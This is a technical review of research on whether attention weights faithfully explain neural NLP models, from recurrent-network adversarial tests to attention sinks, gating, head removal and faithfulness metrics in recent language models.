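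| Task | F1 with learned attention | F1 with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News topics | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention barely helped on the last three tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped the two news tasks from their other tests but kept SST as a borderline case. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, on 20 Newsgroups, therefore came from a task where attention was nearly useless. But the correlations they found for diabetes, where attention helped most, were still below 0.5.

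This test shows whether a network can learn to do without attention, but a network trained with attention may still depend on it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured both effects on IMDB in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. Training a network with uniform weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Imposing uniform weights on a network already trained with attention lowered it by 6.3 points, so that network did use its learned weights.

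### Different random starting points

Any two networks trained on the same data will differ somewhat, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the original network eight more times from different random starting points and compared the resulting attention weights with the original ones. This gave them a baseline for deciding whether Jain and Wallace's replacement weights were unusually different.

On SST, the copies had similar attention weights. On diabetes, the weights for patients without the disease varied considerably between the copies, so it is less remarkable that the replacement weights for those patients were very different.

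Jain and Wiegreffe later noted that this variation can also count against attention. If ordinary retraining changes which words are highlighted, a user cannot rely on one network's map to learn which words matter in general. But each map might still faithfully describe its own network, just as each of the two breast-lesion tables described its own scores. Comparing networks trained from different random starting points therefore tests whether an explanation is reproducible, and faithfulness needs a separate test.

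### Training a network to use different weights

To answer their own objection about free-standing weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete network that tried to match the original's predictions while using very different attention. For each text, it minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original network. TVD is the difference between their predictions, and KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. Raising $\lambda$ rewards the adversary more for moving its attention. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to find one set of parameters that works for all texts.

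The adversaries often made similar predictions to the original models with very different attention weights. On IMDB, one reached an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although the average divergence between their attention weights was 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On SST, the weights could change almost as much with little effect on the predictions. On Diabetes, large changes reduced performance more. An adversary with a divergence of 0.409 kept the original F1 of 0.775, but one with a divergence of 0.646 fell to 0.690.

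Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they argued that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated the effect, because Jain and Wallace's method searched separately for each text and so could move attention further while changing the prediction less. In one review, the search put all the attention on a single word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several.

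An adversary shows that a network can make good predictions with misleading attention, so accuracy alone is not a reason to trust a network's attention weights. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks. It also doesn't prove that the original network's weights were unfaithful, since the adversary is a different network with different hidden states. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2019) supports a related warning that a model may still use a word that gets little attention.

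### Using attention to guide a simpler model

The last test measured whether the weights point to useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler model that processes each word separately, so it can't mix in information from neighbouring words. They then fixed its attention weights in advance and trained the rest. The table gives its F1 score with weights from different sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
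|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights worked better than those the simpler model learned itself. On the diabetes task, they raised F1 from 0.404 to 0.753. This is good evidence that ordinary attention tends to select words that are informative on their own.

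The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. The diabetes result is hard to interpret because that adversary's own F1 had fallen to 0.690. The IMDB comparison is cleaner because the adversary predicted as well as the original network. Its weights still reduced the simpler model's F1 to 0.700, probably because its encoder had moved information about the review into the states of words that carry little meaning on their own.

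On the anaemia dataset, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few informative words dominate the clinical notes, and that this adversary's attention had stayed closer to the original.

The guide test shows that the highlighted words help some model predict the label, but it does not establish faithfulness, because the recurrent network may have relied on other information in the same hidden states. The weights can also pass on information from context, because the recurrent network computed them after processing the whole text.

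From their four tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention learns something meaningful about the relationship between words and predictions. But they agreed that the adversaries should worry anyone who hopes to find a single true explanation in a model's attention.

### Why the answer depends on the task

Vashishth and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting results by comparing different kinds of tasks. They argued that when a classifier takes a single text as input, its attention layer acts as a gate, letting more of some signals through than others. The weights depend only on that text. In tasks with two texts, such as a question and an article, the weights on one text also depend on the other. In translation, they depend on what the network has translated so far.

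The researchers trained and tested networks with uniform weights, and separately shuffled the weights of finished networks. The table shows results for one type of attention:

| Task | Normal score | Trained with uniform weights | Weights shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews (accuracy) | 90.7% | 89.9% | 85.6% |
| AG News topics (accuracy) | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| SNLI sentence pairs (accuracy) | 75.7% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
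| Questions about CNN articles (accuracy) | 63.4% | 32.6% | 8.6% |
| English–German image captions (BLEU) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.6 |

Attention was much more important for pairs of texts and translation than for single-text classification. Removing the largest weight also affected the output more in those tasks than it did in classification of single texts.

For SNLI, the network's design explains much of the difference. The final classifier receives a weighted sum of hidden states from the first sentence, and the second sentence affects the result only by changing the weights. With uniform weights, the classifier had no information about the second sentence, so its accuracy fell to about a third, which is chance level for three answers.

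The fall therefore shows that the weights carry necessary information, but not that the most heavily weighted words explain the answer. Jain and Wallace's correlations for text pairs were no higher than those for most single texts, averaging 0.20 for CNN questions and 0.36 to 0.42 for SNLI.

Even if attention acts as a gate in single-text tasks, its weights could still be informative, because a gate controls which information reaches the output. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that these weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. However, shuffling them lowered accuracy on Yelp reviews from 66.7% to 58.9%, a substantial drop.

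The researchers also asked annotators whether the three most attended words were relevant to the prediction. They used IMDB reviews and bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, and mixed examples with original weights and examples with shuffled weights:

| | IMDB, original | IMDB, shuffled | bAbI, original | bAbI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top words judged relevant | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
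| Prediction correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

Shuffling the attention weights made the maps look meaningless on both IMDB and bAbI, but accuracy barely fell on IMDB and collapsed on bAbI. People found the original maps sensible in both tasks, so they could not tell from a map's appearance how much the prediction depended on it.

The IMDB maps also highlighted words that pointed to opposite labels, such as "great" and "bad" in the same review.

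Vashishth and colleagues found a different pattern in transformers, where shuffling the weights substantially reduced performance even on single texts.

### Hidden states and words

Many of these results depend on whether an attention weight describes a hidden state or a word. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020), a later article for general readers, gives the example of a hidden state at the position of "movie" that is 80% "movie", with the other 20% coming from "the" and "good".

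Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, therefore compared attention with the hidden states directly. Using most of Jain and Wallace's datasets, they grouped the hidden states by attention rank, so that one group contained the most attended state from every text, another the second most attended, and so on. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the states and the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

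In BiLSTMs with additive attention, the type Jain and Wallace mainly reported, the order of the groups closely matched the amount of information they contained. The average correlation was 0.92, measured with a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that gives more importance to the highest attention weights. With dot-product attention, the average across all encoders was only 0.45. Attention was also a poor guide when the weights in a text were nearly equal.

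When Wen and colleagues trained adversaries by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, the correlation fell by no more than 0.09. The adversaries' attention shifted but still favoured the states that contained the most information about the output. This is consistent with the poor results when adversarial weights were used to guide a simpler model. The adversaries could attend to informative states at the positions of uninformative words, but the simpler model received only the words.

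These correlations are much higher than Jain and Wallace's, but they measure something different. Wen and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, so a high correlation does not guarantee that the top state mattered in any particular text. They also acknowledge that a complete explanation would have to connect the hidden states to the input words.

Later studies support the view that recurrent encoders cause much of the problem. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, reports that Tutek and Šnajder found that all inputs to recurrent networks have roughly the same influence on the prediction. If so, moving attention from one state to another would make little difference, as in the example where all the scores were close to 2.

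### What the two sides agreed on

NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research* describes a 2023 workshop whose organisers asked researchers who had published conflicting work to reflect on it together. Jain and Wiegreffe gave a joint talk there. They agreed that both of their search methods had found very different weights that preserved the predictions, though with varying success, and that how useful attention is as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. They concluded that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under some conditions, but that there is no general answer.

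They also noted that the question is much harder for transformers. By their count, a language model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 sets of attention weights for a text of only 100 tokens.

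## Why do attention weight and influence differ inside a transformer?

In a transformer, the effect of a large attention weight depends on the rest of the model. For example, the vector that the weight multiplies may be close to zero, or it may mostly carry information about other words. Researchers have separately measured several reasons why weight and influence differ, first in BERT and later in larger models.

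### The length of the value vector

Since the matrix $W_O$ acts on every term of an attention head's weighted sum in the same way, the head's output at position $i$ equals

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$$

Token $j$ contributes a vector of length $\alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is its attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is its transformed vector. A heatmap shows only the attention weight. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.1. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 4, their contributions have lengths of 0.04 and 0.4, so the second token contributes ten times as much with an eighth of the weight.

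In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of $\|f(x_j)\|$ was 22% of its mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The weights therefore give a rough idea of the relative contributions of most pairs of words within one head, but they are badly misleading for some tokens.

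Weight and influence differ most for the separator, a token that BERT's input format places after each passage. Clark and colleagues found that many heads give it very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has no useful information to add. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's weight and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave it a large weight usually gave it a short vector. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied weight by vector length, the separator's apparent importance largely disappeared, which supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion.

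Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector. Frequency rank was barely correlated with attention weight (0.06). Common words such as "the" therefore contribute less than a heatmap of the weights would suggest.

Kobayashi and colleagues recovered more accurate word alignments from a German-to-English translation transformer when they used the lengths of the weighted vectors instead of the attention weights alone. The choice of layer also mattered. When the network had just written "a" and was about to write "student", earlier layers attended to "ein" (a) and later layers attended to "Schüler" (student).

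A long contribution can have little effect, because the effect also depends on direction. Two contributions of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions cancel out. Length also does not show which output a contribution favours, just as attention weights could not show that "charming" and "dull" pushed a film review's rating in opposite directions.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights that preserved a recurrent network's prediction. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that when a transformer head's input is long enough, there are nearly always alternative weights that leave the head's output exactly the same.

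The proof uses the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Write a head's weights for one position as a row $a$ of $n$ numbers, and stack the vectors $f(x_j)$ as the $n$ rows of a matrix $T$. The head's output is $aT$. Adding a change $\delta$ to the weights leaves the output the same if

$$(a + \delta)T = aT, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta T = 0$$

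In BERT, each $f(x_j)$ comes from a value vector of 64 numbers, so $T$ has rank at most 64, and $\delta T = 0$ gives at most 64 independent equations. A text of 512 tokens has 512 weights, so there are at least 512 − 64 = 448 independent ways to change them without affecting the output.

Some of these changes remain possible even though softmax makes attention weights positive and makes them sum to one. The fixed sum adds a single equation, $\sum_j \delta_j = 0$, and so leaves at least 447 independent changes. Positivity limits the size of a change, but softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so there is always room for a small enough change.

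How far attention weights can change without changing a head's output depends on the weights themselves. Suppose a head has three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Changing the weights from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0 and 0.5 leaves the output at 2. But if the weights start at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, none of them can change by more than 0.02 without changing the output. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that the range of alternative weights can become very small when one token has nearly all the weight. A large change that preserves the output is then possible only if that token's value is an average of the others, as 2 is the average of 1 and 3.

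Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raised another objection in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. It is similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that Jain and Wallace's weights did not come from any trained network. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, which also have only 64 numbers each, so it can't produce every possible table of weights. For each of several film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative tables that preserved the head's output, but no queries and keys of that size could have produced any of these tables.

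This shows that the true range of alternatives is much smaller than Brunner and colleagues' count suggests. But the test used random alternatives, so it could easily have missed the few that a head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that the weights may not be unique. They also trained a version with value vectors of 512 numbers, in which the weights were unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. This version was more accurate than the standard version with the same key size on all ten classification tasks, though it also had more parameters.

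Different attention weights can produce the same output, so a visible difference between two heatmaps may have no effect. If a word appears twice and both copies have the same value vector, a head can move 0.3 of its weight from one copy to the other without changing its output. As in recurrent networks, this non-uniqueness doesn't make the original weights false.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this made no difference for texts shorter than 64 tokens, but the longer the text, the less the effective weights resembled the original ones. The middle-layer peak in attention to the separator token disappeared, as it did when Kobayashi and colleagues took vector lengths into account.

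Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one, which makes them harder to interpret. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) adjusted the method to keep the sum at one and argued that the adjusted weights are never negative. A counterexample is three tokens with the values 0, 1 and −1 and the weights 0.001, 0.949 and 0.05, for which the adjusted weights are about 0.333, 0.783 and −0.116.

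### Positions that hold many words

A heatmap labels each position with its input word, but the vector at that position changes in every layer. In the review "the plot was not good", an early head may copy information from "not" to the position of "good". A later head that attends to that position then receives something closer to "not good", while the heatmap highlights only "good".

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each vector in BERT still came from its own token. For every position $j$ and layer $l$, they calculated how strongly the vector $e_j^l$ responds to a small change in each input token $x_i$, and divided by the total over all tokens:

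$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_k\|}$$

They applied this to 408 pairs of sentences with an average of 58 tokens per pair:

| After layer | Median share from the position's own token | Positions where another token had a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Even after one layer, more than two thirds of a typical vector came from other tokens. Most of that share came from nearby words, although distant words contributed more in later layers. The percentages are approximate because gradients describe only the effects of very small changes to the input.

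The labels on a heatmap still carry some meaning, however. A position's own token usually remained the largest single contributor to its vector, and a simple linear method could identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. A vector can thus remain recognisable as "good" even when most of its content comes from the context. The problem is greater for explanations that add up the weights on a position across layers, because that position holds a different mixture at each layer.

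### Paths that bypass attention

Attention weights also leave out much of the calculation. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream, so the final vector at position $i$ is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added:

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \left(\text{attention output}_i + \text{feed-forward output}_i\right)$$

The original vector $x_i^{(0)}$ reaches the end of the network without passing through any head. The feed-forward networks have no attention weights, but they can strengthen, cancel or transform the heads' outputs. If the stream at a position has a length of 10 and a head adds a vector of length 0.4, removing that vector changes the stream by about 4%. If the stream had a length of 1, removing the same vector would change it by about 40%, but the head's attention heatmap would look the same.

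*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example in the Llama and Qwen language models. One or two early layers, mainly through their feed-forward networks, make a few numbers in the first token's vector very large. These numbers stay in the residual stream through most of the model and are typically 100 to 1,000 times larger than anything the layers in between add to them. Near the end, another layer cancels them by adding numbers of about the same size with the opposite sign.

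The huge numbers do affect attention indirectly. Before each attention step, these models rescale every vector to a standard length, which leaves little of the first token's vector except those few numbers. That rescaled vector is nearly the same for every text, so many heads can easily learn queries that match it.

### Why softmax encourages attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that sinks occur in nearly every kind of transformer. In BERT they are usually the separator and other special tokens, and in image models they are often patches of background. In Llama and other models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. The survey cites a finding that in 98% of heads, this token frequently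 has the largest weight.

A common explanation starts from the requirement that the weights sum to one. A head that attends from verbs to their subjects has no useful information to add when the current token is a comma, but softmax can't give every token a weight of zero. Low scores don't help, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If 100 tokens all have a score of −10, each gets a weight of 1%, just as it would if they all had a score of 10. The head would then add an average of 100 unrelated value vectors to the residual stream.

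A sink with a short value vector solves this problem. Suppose the head gives 95% of its weight to a token whose transformed vector has a length of 0.01, and the remaining 5% to tokens with vectors of length 4. The output then has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 4, or about 0.21, so the head is almost switched off. The first token works well as the sink in a left-to-right model because every later token can attend to it.

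Almost any token produces the huge numbers described above when it comes first in a text. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models, and at least 98% of each model's tokens produced them in the first position. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the smallest GPT-2 step by step. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for the first position into one with a few very large numbers, from which later layers compute keys that point in an unusual direction. GPT-2 also adds a constant learned vector to every query, and this vector points in nearly the same direction as those keys. Every token therefore gives the first position a high attention score, whatever either token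 means.

The researchers tested this account on 300 samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code. They changed one part of the model at a time and measured the average weight that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position:

| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's word vector | 56.1% |
| Replace the first position's marker with the second's | 1.7% |
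| Remove the constant from every query | 25.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 28.3% |

The position marker causes the sink in GPT-2, and the word itself has almost no effect. This explanation doesn't apply to every transformer, because many models develop sinks without a constant in their queries or without position markers of this kind. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce the same pattern through different circuits, so a method that removes sinks from one model may not work on another.

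### Two computations behind one pattern

A sink's value vector isn't always short. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) showed that sinks that look the same on an attention map can come from two different computations. In one, the head suppresses its own update by attending to a token with almost no content. In the other, which the paper calls broadcast, the sink has a value vector of normal length, and the head adds roughly the same vector to many positions at once.

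They first produced each type in a small model trained on an artificial task. For suppression, they trained a single head to copy some tokens and output zero for others. The head learned to attend to a sink with a near-zero value vector whenever the correct output was zero. For broadcast, they trained a two-layer model to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. Most of the attention in one layer went to the selected token, whose value vector was as long as those of other tokens.

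Fesser and colleagues then looked for the same signs in large image transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens. In DINOv2-G, they found both types. Suppression sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while broadcast sinks were concentrated in deeper layers. To confirm that the two types worked differently, the researchers edited the sinks and measured the change in the model's final patch vectors:

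| Edit | Suppression sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the sink's value vector from another image | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Use an ordinary token's value vector | Larger change | Large change |
| Remove the attention to the sink | Larger change | Large change |

The results for suppression sinks show why weight and influence are hard to compare. Erasing the sink's content had little effect because it contributed almost nothing, but removing the attention to it had a larger effect because the other tokens then received its share. The weight on the sink matters because it reduces the weight on other tokens, and it is not evidence that the sink's content was important. Similarly, deleting "film" from the invented film review changed the prediction mainly by giving more weight to "charming" and "dull".

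In the broadcast heads, replacing a sink's value vector with one from another image changed relatively little, so the shared vector was mostly the same for every image. "Broadcast" here seems to mean adding something close to a constant rather than a summary of the particular image. The experiments covered only image models and artificial tasks, and broadcast sinks may be more or less common in language models.

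### What gated attention changes

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a model with a proper off switch should need fewer of them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested such a switch at Alibaba's Qwen team. After a head has computed its weighted sum $o_i$, the model multiplies each number in it by a gate value between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token's vector $x_i$:

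$$o_i \leftarrow o_i \odot \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A head can now produce an output near zero whatever its attention weights are.

The researchers trained several versions of a model with 15 billion parameters and measured how much attention went to the first token:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token |
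|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| One gate value for each number in a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One gate value for each head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| Gate on the value vectors, before the weighted sum | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

The last row is strong evidence for the off-switch explanation, because a gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact even though it adds a similar calculation to the model. Gating the value vectors works less well, probably because that gate depends on the token being read, not the token reading it, so it can't switch a head off for just one position.

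Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters. Adding a gate for each number in a head's output cut their measure of sink frequency from 46.0% to 4.5%, and adding one gate per head cut it to 6.4%. Gates with fixed values only reduced it to between 41% and 44%. None of these changes made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

The same researchers also found that sinks depend on the training data. When they trained a model to predict only tokens with at least 1,024 tokens before them, the measure fell to 13.0% without any gate. With at least 2,048 preceding tokens and the same maximum length, it fell to 1.2%. They suggest that sinks help certain heads focus on nearby words and ignore the rest of the text, and that training on short texts encourages this.

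Gating also has practical benefits. Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 60.8% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 58.8% without a gate, and gating slowed the model by less than 2%. When they extended the maximum input of smaller models to 128,000 tokens, the gated version scored 58.8 on a test of long texts, compared with 31.7 for the ordinary version.

With the gate, the first token no longer dominates the attention map, so the weights on other words are easier to see. But the gate is also another factor that the map leaves out. If a head gives "dull" a weight of 0.6 and its gate values are all about 0.02, the gate shrinks the word's contribution by a factor of 50. Strong reductions are normal, since the average gate value is 0.116.

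Gating may also move some of the computation elsewhere. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to an image transformer, suppression sinks fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They then added a separate channel that could send shared information to all positions without attention, and a training penalty that encouraged the model to use it. This reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image. Qiu and colleagues' percentages cover only the first token, so they can't be used to tell whether gated language models develop new sinks at other positions.

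### Removing whole heads

A head with a striking attention map may be unnecessary to the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies that tested this by removing heads. Michel and colleagues set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero, one at a time, and found that most contributed little to performance. Voita and colleagues had the model learn during training which heads it could do without. Both teams could remove most heads without a catastrophic drop in performance.

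According to the review, Michel and colleagues also found that removing some heads with high attention weights had almost no effect on performance, while some less prominent heads were critical. Since every head's weights sum to one, "high" must mean that a head concentrates its attention on a few tokens. Sinks may explain part of this finding. A head that gives 95% of its weight to a token with almost no content has a very clear attention map but adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so removing it has little effect on the model.

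A head can also be removable because another head does the same job. Suppose two heads each copy "not" to the end of a review, and the next layer needs only one copy. Removing either head leaves the prediction unchanged, so testing heads one at a time would make both seem unimportant, but removing both could reverse the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about tests that treat the parts of an input as independent, and their warning also applies to the parts of a model.

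When a head is removed, other heads can compensate even if they didn't previously do the same job. Later heads compute their queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so removing an earlier head's output changes what they attend to and what they pass on. They may then supply some of the missing information. Kadem and Zheng mention this compensation as one reason the effect of removing a head is hard to interpret. A small drop in performance shows that the model can perform nearly as well without the head, but the head may still have been important to the original prediction.

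Removing a head can also make it seem more important than it is. Removal sets the head's output to zero, which later layers may never have received from it during training, and this unfamiliar input can itself cause errors. Some researchers therefore replace the output with its average over many texts, which keeps the vectors closer to those that later layers normally receive.

Removing heads in groups would reveal more of the overlap between them, but the number of tests grows quickly with group size. BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

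## How faithful are attention weights in recent language models?

To test attention in a current language model, researchers usually turn it into one score per word, either by averaging the heads or by choosing a single layer or head. They then keep or remove the words with the highest scores and measure how the output changes. The results differ widely between models and tasks, and depend on what replaces the removed words.

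### Keeping and removing words

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model assigns to its original prediction when it reads the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-ranked words. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can then be written as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is favourable. If its confidence falls to 30% without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If its confidence is 85% with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05, where lower is better.

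Both measures run the model on text with words missing. Keeping a fifth of a 200-word review leaves 40 scattered words, which resemble almost nothing in the training data. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that a model's response to such text may not reflect how it processed the original. Its confidence may drop sharply only because it handles incomplete sentences poorly.

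Removing random words also breaks sentences, so a comparison with random words helps to separate that damage from the effect of losing the chosen words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) made a similar comparison in 120 tests of written reasoning steps. The usual scores and the comparison with random steps led to different verdicts in 53 tests. In 49 of those, the usual score was favourable even though the chosen steps did not clearly beat random ones.

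### Win rates against random words

ICE measures how much of a prediction survives when the model reads only the highlighted words:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction, and $s(\emptyset)$ is its score for an empty text. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlighted words beat.

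They fill the gaps in two ways. Deletion closes them up, while infill replaces each missing word with one from another text and blocks words that would give away the answer. Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. The score for an empty text is 0.50, and attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive":

| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
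| Text the model reads | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

The explanation is the same in both columns, but its retention is half as high under infill. Neither text is natural, and although infill preserves the length of the original, the new words may carry signals of their own. The choice of method can matter even more than in this example. In a small test on GPT-2, attention's win rate was about 13% when words were replaced with padding or "unknown" markers, compared with 60% when they were deleted.

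In the main experiment, Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts from each of four English tasks. They averaged attention over all layers and heads and kept the top 20% of tokens. Each cell gives the win rate under deletion, then under infill:

| Model | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | News topics (AG News) |
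|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 61% / 52% | 44% / 38% | 64% / 68% | 71% / 73% |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45% / 46% | 50% / 49% | 67% / 66% | 57% / 51% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53% / 53% | 71% / 92% | 86.4% / 42.6% | 56% / 57% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53% / 52% | 53% / 75% | 85% / 74% | 48% / 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68% / 60% | 95% / 96% | 77.3% / 77.5% | 62% / 60% |
| Mistral (7B) | 58% / 56% | 84% / 90% | 71% / 68% | 52% / 43% |
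| DeepSeek (7B) | 62% / 54% | 85% / 81% | 64% / 66% | 49% / 47% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention looks highly faithful under deletion but worse than random under infill. For Qwen on the same task, the two methods agree almost exactly, so the Qwen result is much better evidence. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%. Attention meets this standard under both methods in 11 of the 28 cases, nearly all on long reviews or sentence pairs. In four cases it is worse than random under both.

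Even a high win rate is limited evidence, because many random sets consist largely of words like "the" and "of" and are easy to beat. The test also measures only whether the highlighted words are enough to preserve the prediction, not whether the model needed them.

On short reviews, gradients had a lower win rate than attention under deletion for all seven models, and they often picked an opening "a" instead of the adjectives. Across all four tasks, 18 of the 56 deletion results were worse than random, and 14 of those came from gradients. But gradients produced the highest win rate in the study, 97% for Llama 3.1 on sentence pairs.

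The win rates showed little relation to human judgement. Annotators had marked the words that justified each e-SNLI label, and Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the models' highlights overlapped with those words. For the three models they checked, the correlation between overlap and win rate was below 0.04. With about 350 to 490 texts per model, they could have missed a weak relationship, but the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to test faithfulness by human judgement.

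### A larger model and frozen weights

Huang and Chan tested attention in Llama-3.1-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They randomly set some of the words' input vectors to zero instead of deleting words, using each explanation's scores as probabilities. They also adjusted the scores so that every explanation kept the same share of words on average. Without this adjustment, a test on IMDB reviews kept about 80 words for random scores and 17 for attention, so the two could not be compared fairly.

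They averaged the results over five tasks and scaled both measures so that higher is better:

| Explanation | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Four gradient-based methods | 0.590–0.603 | 0.366–0.385 |
| Huang and Chan's own method | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Raw attention did surprisingly well in Huang and Chan's comparison of eight explanations, ranking first on sufficiency and second on comprehensiveness. In two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it again beat random scores on sufficiency but was about level with them on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroing the input vectors doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs either.

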